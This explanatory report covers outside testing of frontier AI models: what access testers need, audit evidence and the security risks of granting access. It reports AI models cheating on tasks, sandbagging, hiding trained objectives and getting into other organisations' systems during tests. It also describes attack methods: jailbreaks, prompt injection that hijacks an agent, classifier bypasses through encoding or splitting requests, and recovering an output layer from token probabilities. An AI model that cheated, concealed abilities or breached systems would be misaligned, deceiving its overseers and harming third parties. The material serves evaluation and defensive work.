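# Trusting outside testers of AI models: access, security and vetting

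## Who tests AI models from outside, and why is trust a problem?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking an AI system, or trying to make it do harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have their own staff for this. They also pay or invite outside organisations to test their models before and after release. These outside testers often need access the public never gets, such as a login to an unannounced model, a version that refuses less, or sometimes a view of the model's inner workings. All of these can leak, and a careless or dishonest tester can misuse them.

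### What the tests look for

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause large-scale harm. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives weapons development and automated cyberattacks as examples. Testers want to see the model at its strongest in these tests, because a refusal hides ability. The British government's AI Security Institute tests hacking skill with a format borrowed from hacking contests, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model some tools, and count a success if it finds the flag. They also run human uplift studies, which compare people who have the AI's help on a task with people who have only existing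 tools such as internet search.

Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals and filters still work when someone tries to get round them. The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that tricks the model into ignoring its safety training. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will extract help with chemical weapons as 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

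A model may also do harm that nobody asked for, so propensity tests look for tendencies to deceive, cheat or sabotage. Gray Swan, for example, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and found that Gemini 4 Neon did so in 8% of runs. Propensity testing isn't always clearly separated from safeguard testing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "propensity" for a model's response to any risky input, from a request for self-harm instructions to an innocent question about the dose of a drug. The difference between propensity and capability is clearer, and it matters when interpreting results. A model that can plan a cyberattack may refuse every request to do so, and a model that reliably refuses such requests may still cheat when working alone.

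### Who the testers are

Irregular is a commercial vendor, paid by developers, that concentrates on cybersecurity. It has larger competitors. In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen among the many firms that evaluate AI systems for clients.

METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete by itself. It relies on donations and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies do not fund it, but they supply model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Apollo Research, another independent evaluation organisation, specialises in testing for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

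The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. When testing, it can draw on the state's knowledge of national security threats, which private testers mostly lack.

### What changes hands in an engagement

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which are set during training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers without going through the developer. Developers of closed models therefore keep the file on their own machines and let others send text to the model over a network. The address that receives the text is called an endpoint, and a private endpoint answers only approved users. Users show they are approved with a credential, such as a password or an API key, which is a long secret string that a program sends with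 each request. If someone steals a tester's key, the server cannot distinguish the thief's use of it from the tester's.

Testers differ in how much access they have. A tester with black-box access gets only the model's outputs, much as an ordinary customer does. Grey-box access shows the tester some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives each candidate for the next word, or lets the tester train the model a little further. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the weights.

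METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public write-up. In a footnote, METR defends this sort of arrangement, arguing that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence.

A tester can do much of its work before it gets access to the model. AISI writes up its methods and drafts its report format in advance, so staff can begin as soon as access opens. Under its scheme, the quickest automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report, and the most thorough ones, with human experts, can take several weeks. But testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) sometimes got only days, on a single endpoint that they shared with other testers and that cut them off at a usage cap.

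OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, a reduced-safeguard model that lacks some of the filters or refusals of the public product. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for Codex, its software for running a model as a coding agent, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. Some engagements depend more on documents than on queries. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

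Testing also creates sensitive material. Each exchange with the model leaves a transcript on the tester's systems, and the transcript of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. METR (2026) says it protects confidential information by giving every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation generate or read the model's answers.

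The findings go back to the developer and, after any redactions, to the public. Someone must then close the testers' access. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for the end of the engagement, because anyone who finds a forgotten account can still use it.

### Who has to trust whom

The developer has to trust the tester's security and competence, but can't fully observe either. It can read the tester's policies and ask for a certificate. METR, for example, checks the backgrounds of its staff, allows logins to most services only from approved devices, and holds a SOC 2 Type I certification. This certification gives an auditor's opinion that an organisation had designed its controls suitably as of a certain date. It is useful, but it doesn't show that everyone followed the controls afterwards.

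Competence is harder still to judge, because good testers must make choices that the result depends on. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on tasks METR used to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR disclosed that the estimate depended on this choice, but a less careful tester could have published either number alone. METR also considers its test unreliable at the upper figure.

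An outside tester sees only the endpoint's outputs, so it cannot check that the model behind the endpoint is the one that will be released, with the same filters around it. The two can differ even if everyone is honest, because developers keep adjusting their safeguards until just before release. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it could not verify that the final configuration of the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that it did.

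*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from school exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The paper fits this method to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and shows that it can detect a change of model behind an API. This may help testers a little, because they could compare the model they examined with the one the public gets, but only after its release.

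Testers also need to keep their questions secret. A developer that has seen the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then measures memory. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, and AISI asks for guarantees that developers will not log its queries. But developers have good reason to log queries, even though the logs expose the tester's questions. Hurel and colleagues list logging sessions and reviewing query patterns among the defences against a tester, or a thief with a tester's key, who secretly collects the model's answers to build a copy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that aims to protect both sides' privacy, in which, according to Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

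The public sees only a report, if there is one, and must take on trust both the test and the access the testers had. Miles Brundage and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The security researcher Thorsten Holz gives a recent example in *Who checks what AI can do?* OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models under test got into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for saying so, but notes that nobody outside could have discovered or verified it.

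Published reports vary in how much they reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR could state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, but readers still have to accept the conclusions without seeing that evidence.

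### More access, better tests, larger losses

Giving testers more access makes their findings more reliable, but it also makes a failure on their side more harmful, often for the same reason. AISI considers it essential to have a version of the model without trained refusals, because otherwise a tester may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. A criminal would also want that version most. AISI adds that testers trying to draw out a model's full abilities may produce a system more dangerous than the one they received.

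Deeper access to a model can make testing more accurate, but it also increases the security risk. Hurel and colleagues, citing earlier work by Stephen Casper and others, note that testers who see only a model's outputs may mistake what causes them, and that seeing the internals helps to correct this. But a tester who can read all the weights has everything needed to copy the model exactly. Hurel and colleagues rate plain querying among the lowest overall risks, though not as risk-free. They rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the highest risk, because an intruder could use it to remove the safety training or plant a hidden fault. These ratings are only indicative. They are based on published research, known incidents and consultation with experts, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats remain hypothetical. Google supported the project.

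### Why developers use outsiders anyway

A developer has several reasons to accept these risks rather than avoid them by testing alone, even though it knows its own model best and has the deepest access. Hurel and colleagues argue that the speed of the work and commercial pressure leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. Specialists also bring knowledge that a developer may lack, such as AISI's on national security. And others have limited reason to trust a developer's assurance about its own product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the information and report their conclusions. Anthropic asks that these evaluators have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

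Timing limits what outside testing can achieve. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. This concern has led to recent interest in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its own staff.

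Even a review of documents can catch errors that insiders missed. In a report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and cited a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

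## How much access does a good test need?

METR needed only documents to find the flaws in Anthropic's survey. But testers have to query a model to find its flaws, and they may miss some unless they can also look inside the model or train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for this deeper access. Later experiments support the argument for some kinds of flaw but not for others.

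### What each kind of access adds

A tester who sees only a model's final outputs can prove that a failure exists by producing it but can't rule failures out, because nobody can try every input. A developer can make this black-box access much more useful without showing any internals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count models with reduced safeguards, snapshots from earlier in training and a switch for the safety filters as black-box access. With the switch, a tester can find out whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

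A tester who can see the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) needs fewer queries. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, a tester who can read the probabilities will see the 0.1% probability in one query. The advantage is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which can vary between tries.

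A model's raw chain of thought can help a tester tell whether the model was unable to do a task, refused to do it, or deliberately did it badly. It doesn't prove which, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they made those decisions, according to evidence cited by Casper and colleagues.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Safety training may hide a harmful ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid the safety training almost entirely. A tester who can fine-tune the model therefore gets a better estimate of what it could do for someone who stole it, or for a customer whom the developer lets fine-tune it.

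Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in them associated with behavior such as deception. Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output, so an attack program can use them to choose promising changes instead of guessing. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, holding the weights adds only the ability to copy them, because a tester could do everything else through an interface that ran its programs on the developer's machines.

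Besides access to the model itself, testers can use information about how the developer built and deployed it, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Training data can show where a bias or a dangerous piece of knowledge came from. The developer's own test results let outsiders focus on what the developer has not checked, and documents about safeguards show which filters exist and where to probe for weaknesses.

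### The case that outputs are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box, as far as the public knew. They argued that this makes testers rely on hunches about which inputs matter, so testers are likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden fault that only a particular trigger sets off. Testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

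Part of their evidence is that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on other models, whose weights were public. Researchers used gradients to find strings of text that got past an open model's safeguards, then tried the same strings on the closed models. These black-box attacks therefore depended on white-box access to a similar model.

They make a more ambitious argument about ruling out faults, using the example of sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's views. A tester who can only prompt the model can only check whether its answers shift with the user's politics. A tester with access to the model's internals could check whether any classifier can tell from its activations whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If none can, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to users' politics than any number of sample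 answers.

Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act. It said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, which reveals much less about a language model than its weights do.

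Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks compete with white-box ones, particularly against language models, and that some of the best are prompts written by hand. They still want testers to have access to a model's internals as well, because black-box and white-box attacks find different failures. Gradient searches find strings that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think to type.

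### Which findings need internals

Researchers have since tested the argument by planting known faults in models and asking others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to behave in whatever way it predicted would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They did this partly with invented documents describing 52 scoring errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found it, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

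This seems to support Casper and colleagues, but access to the training data may have mattered more than access to the model's internals. All three successful teams succeeded by finding the few training documents that described the scoring errors. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more readable features, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search method could have replicated its solution. They also warn that the search may have been unrealistically easy because the documents stated the secret outright, and that four teams are too few to rank the methods.

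Black-box tools did better in a larger experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. When it could only chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format.

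White-box tools helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models. A tool meant to steer models towards honesty lowered the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%.

These results don't establish how much access human testers need. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence its tools had produced. The black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the models that best resisted confessing. "Black-box" access here includes more than a public chat window offers, since a developer has to let testers feed the model raw text or write the first words of its reply.

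The case for letting testers fine-tune a model is stronger when the model hides an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led from AISI, looked at sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the team had planted to cause false alarms.

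A second team spent 160 person-hours on the five models using prompts, transcripts and probes. It classified only one correctly and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, the team caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in models with passwords than in models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

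Changing a model may also help testers predict whether attacks that need no special access will succeed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares attacks on a model's weights or activations with attacks through its inputs. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back. Testers might therefore learn something about how well a model will resist attack prompts that nobody has written yet.

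Time and inventive prompts may be enough to find jailbreaks in a public product. Fine-tuning seems worth asking for when testers want to estimate the most a model can do, and a developer can offer it without handing over the weights. The case for access to activations depends more on future progress. If probes become reliable, they could help testers rule out faults, which prompts can't do, but the probes in Taylor and colleagues' experiment were easy to mislead.

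### Missed dangers and false alarms

A test can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive). A false negative may lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. After a false positive, the developer may delay a harmless model or restrict it needlessly.

Access can affect the two differently. Suppose testers examine 100 models, of which 10 can give serious help with a cyberattack and 90 can't.

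| Invented test | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Harmless models flagged (of 90) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 4 | 9 | 6 of 15 |
| Prompts and fine-tuning | 1 | 18 | 9 of 27 |
| Prompts, fine-tuning and time to recheck | 1 | 4 | 9 of 13 |

With fine-tuning, testers catch three more of the dangerous models here, but they also raise twice as many false alarms. The results improve on both counts only when the testers have time to recheck each flagged model. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both kinds of error, and they count time and resources as part of access.

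### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues also propose three Access Levels, so that developers and testers can say how much access they are offering or asking for. Each level includes everything in the one before. The "system prompt" in the table is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and "scaffolding" is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | When recommended |
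|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; earlier snapshots; reduced-safeguard versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; the model's tools and permissions; brief statements about internal tests; safeguards and how well the filters perform | At least 20 | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Settings for tools, data access and sampling; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 | Significant jumps in capability |
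| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and filters; fine-tuning towards an objective the tester sets | Detailed contents of training data; scaffolding design; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or when privacy tools can support white-box access |

The levels draw on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. AL3 is more experimental, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

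The scheme is less clear about time. The paper says that testers at AL1 have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones and that those at AL2 have more, but it sets the same minimum of 20 working days for both. In practice, testers have had much less. Apollo Research and AISI got about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Access to token probabilities can offset a short deadline, because testers then need fewer runs to get a reliable figure. But a full description of the training data may not help testers find a backdoor, and a tester with three days will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

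The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box mean different things in different papers. Charnock and colleagues class reading the chain of thought as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class most of it as grey-box. A test report that gives only one of these labels therefore leaves readers unsure what the testers could do.

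### What deeper access produced in 2025

Some of the best public evidence from real systems comes from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September 2025 the two companies described what they had shared and what the testers found.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both organisations early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters for catching jailbreaks. It supplied models at every stage from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the bare model and then adapt it to each added defence. Testers could also read design documents, lists of known weaknesses and detailed content rules. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew how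 close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

The testers found that hidden instructions could mislead the classifiers, and that harmful requests could get past them when written in code or split into harmless-looking pieces. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, which works across many harmful requests. Anthropic could patch some of these flaws one by one, but another discovery led it to restructure its safeguards.

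OpenAI gave AISI similar access and a little more, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts for the tests. The work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described flaws in how OpenAI had put the product together, which tests of the model alone would have missed. These flaws let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

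CAISI needed less privileged access for its main result. CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, before its release but attacked it afterwards. It found two security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. Then it combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. In about half of its attempts, it could take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

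Nobody ran the same tests without the special access, so it is hard to say how many of these discoveries depended on it. The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the institute's work with concrete security improvements. But both accounts come from the partners themselves and describe successes.

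OpenAI cautions that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for real attackers to reach, because they can't see the monitors' reasoning and can be banned. By the end of the collaboration, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off so many alarms along the way that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

This access was voluntary, and a developer can grant it for one model and withhold it for the next. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested the model's predecessor.

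### Practical obstacles

Even with generous access, testers can have little usable time. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws partly on its contributors' experience to list the obstacles, including problems with the service itself. Some bugs appear only after a test has run for hours, and very large models can be so slow that the connection times out. Developers also introduce new settings, such as one for how long a model reasons, and these can break a test that worked the day before.

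Rate limits, which cap how many queries a tester can send in a given time, can be "crushingly low". Suppose a tester wants to run 500 tasks ten times each, and the limit allows 50 runs an hour. Running continuously, the test will take 100 hours, which is more than half of a one-week window and doesn't include time to investigate odd results.

The model may also change during the test. The developer may update it, which can invalidate earlier results, or may switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when its servers are overloaded. Testers have few ways to detect this. Some of their results may then come from a model the developer never meant them to test, and a less capable substitute makes false negatives more likely.

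Testing periods often last only days and rarely more than a few weeks, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Outside testers also have a fraction of developers' computing power, staff and specialised tools. Developers could easily fix some of these problems without exposing more of the model's internals, by providing a stable version of the model, higher usage limits and a contact who answers questions.

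### When less access may be enough

Developers can fairly argue that not every test justifies the exposure that comes with deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, but also says that it carries less risk than deeper access, works whatever the model's design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. If a company wants to know whether strangers can jailbreak its chatbot, a tester with only a stranger's access may be the most realistic one. Anthropic says that its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find the subtler problems.

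Deeper access also takes up developers' staff time, may delay a release, and creates more opportunities for leaks and misuse. Audits that use it cost more, too. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, very roughly, that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A developer could reasonably decline to pay for the more thorough audit every time it makes a small update.

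But developers also have less respectable reasons to keep testers out. Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management, which can damage a company's reputation or create legal liability. They add that a weak audit can do harm if it gives the public false confidence in a system. Charnock and colleagues' access levels are a reasonable compromise because they reserve the deepest access for the models where missing a danger would matter most.

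Testers who run a limited test can still be honest about its limits. For its lowest level of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a sample conclusion that states the length of the test (three weeks), the access (an API) and the finding (no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack). Readers can see that the testers never trained the model or looked inside it, and that three weeks of prompting may not have revealed everything it can do.

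## What can go wrong when a tester holds the keys?

Access that helps testers find more flaws also gives thieves more to steal. Hurel and colleagues set out to list what could go wrong, because they thought developers were restricting access over security worries that nobody had properly mapped. Their May 2026 RUSI report, which Google supported, draws on 39 experts and on three online workshops that RUSI ran between October and December 2025. Developers, who grant access, and testers, who ask for it, took part alongside cybersecurity specialists and policy experts.

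The report covers closed models and private testers. It focuses on human attackers and human mistakes, and mostly leaves out harm a model might do by itself during a test, as happened when models under test got into real companies' systems.

### Seven risks

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories and give a recent example of each.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
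| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy of the model, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on its answers | OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | US charges that a former Google employee stole information about its AI data centres |
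| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose maker adapted an open model |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let hidden text in an email extract private data |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | The appearance of Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network in 2023 |
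| Credential compromise | Someone gets hold of a tester's password or key | The theft of login tokens from a chatbot supplier, Salesloft, which opened its customers' data to the thieves |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period, and someone uses it | A contractor's unprotected folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models |

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. Their example is a criminal who used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including emergency services.

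Manipulation changes the model itself, so the harm lasts and can reach everyone who later uses the altered version. A safety bypass leaves the model unchanged and works only in the session where someone uses it. Examples include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read.

Stolen keys and forgotten accounts can accompany any of the other risks, because they give an intruder whatever access the tester had.

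### Which risks are real so far

RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* lists distinguishing existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge. The examples in the table are real events or allegations, but few involve testers, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. The LLaMA leak comes closest, because Meta had given the model to approved outside researchers before the weights appeared online. If DeepSeek did copy OpenAI's models, it did so by querying them through the API. WormGPT's maker started from a model anyone could download.

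The unprotected folder is a better example of accidental exposure than of access persistence. A contractor set it up incorrectly, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. The report therefore has no documented case of access persistence.

Researchers have demonstrated some of the other risks only in experiments, where they planted backdoors that survived safety training and fine-tuned a model to remove its safety training. A dishonest tester with the right access, or an intruder using that tester's account, could presumably do the same, but Hurel and colleagues give no case of either doing so.

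### Which access is most dangerous

The main product of the workshops was the Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of the seven risks and to weaponisation. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is.

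| Access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials | None |
| Changing internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | None |
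| System settings | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and scaffolding | Persistence | Safety bypass | None |
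| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass |

The ability to change a model's internals has four high ratings, and no other kind of access has more than two. An intruder with this access can remove the safety training or plant a backdoor, and can keep making changes as long as the access stays open.

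The risk depends on which copy of the model the tester can change. If a tester fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, the public product doesn't change. The danger in that case is that someone steals or misuses the copy, which may have lost its safety training. If the tester's changes could reach the public version, those changes could affect every customer.

Hurel and colleagues draw some conclusions that don't match their ratings. They count queries and test results as the least risky kinds of access overall, yet system settings have no high rating. They also say that stolen credentials amplify threats across every kind of access, but they mark credential compromise as not applicable to tools and scaffolding, the category that includes API keys. They expect to revise the matrix as evidence accumulates.

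The matrix cites published research for many of its entries on theft, manipulation and safety bypass, but for none on credential compromise or access persistence. Both are familiar in ordinary computer security, so the lack of AI research on them may not matter much. But a stolen key and a misused permission, rather than attacks on a model's internals, led to the trouble at METR in March 2026 and apparently to the unauthorised use of an Anthropic model in April.

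*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, has a similar matrix but addresses the broader question of how access to AI models affects the risk they pose to individuals, groups and society. Hurel and colleagues' matrix is more useful to a developer deciding what access to give a particular tester.

### How modest access can lead to more

A developer who judges each kind of access separately may underestimate the danger. Hurel and colleagues borrow cybersecurity's idea of a "kill chain", which treats an attack as a series of stages starting with reconnaissance. An intruder who gets only a tester's results can learn which attacks worked and which defences the developer relies on. Knowing the system prompt makes it easier to write a successful prompt injection. An intruder may be able to use an ordinary account to look for a more powerful one.

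Queries alone can reveal part of a model's internals. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which Hurel and colleagues cite. Their method relies on how a language model chooses its next token. In its last step, the model takes a list of internal numbers, h, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

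scores = W × h

The list h is much shorter than the list of scores. It may have 2,000 numbers when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 2,000 columns of W, whatever question the user asks.

If h had only two numbers, at least one of any three lists of scores would be a weighted sum of the other two, even if each list had 100,000 entries. With a real model, an attacker can collect many lists and count how many are independent of one another, which gives the length of h. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, except for a change of coordinates that the scores don't determine.

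Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole table for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They found that h had 1,024 numbers in Ada and 2,048 in Babbage. They also found the length of h in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

The attack recovered only one of the model's many layers, which was not enough to run the model. It is also too old to show how exposed today's APIs are. But it worked because the APIs returned information about token probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues want testers to have those probabilities from their second level of access upwards. A developer can reasonably provide them to a tester and still withhold them from the public.

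### A stolen key at METR

METR (2026) gives the best public account of a tester's own security failures. It described two incidents in August and called them near-misses. METR sorts its data into four classes, which largely determined how much harm the incidents could do.

METR sorts information into four classes by sensitivity. The least sensitive is what it has already published. The second includes unpublished results and transcripts from public models, along with the API keys for those models. The third covers private models and hidden chains of thought, including the transcripts and the keys that give access to them, as well as any key to a model without its usual safeguards. The most sensitive class is confidential business information, such as how a company trains its models or when it plans to release one. METR keeps the third and fourth classes behind internal barriers and makes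 the first two easier for its researchers to use.

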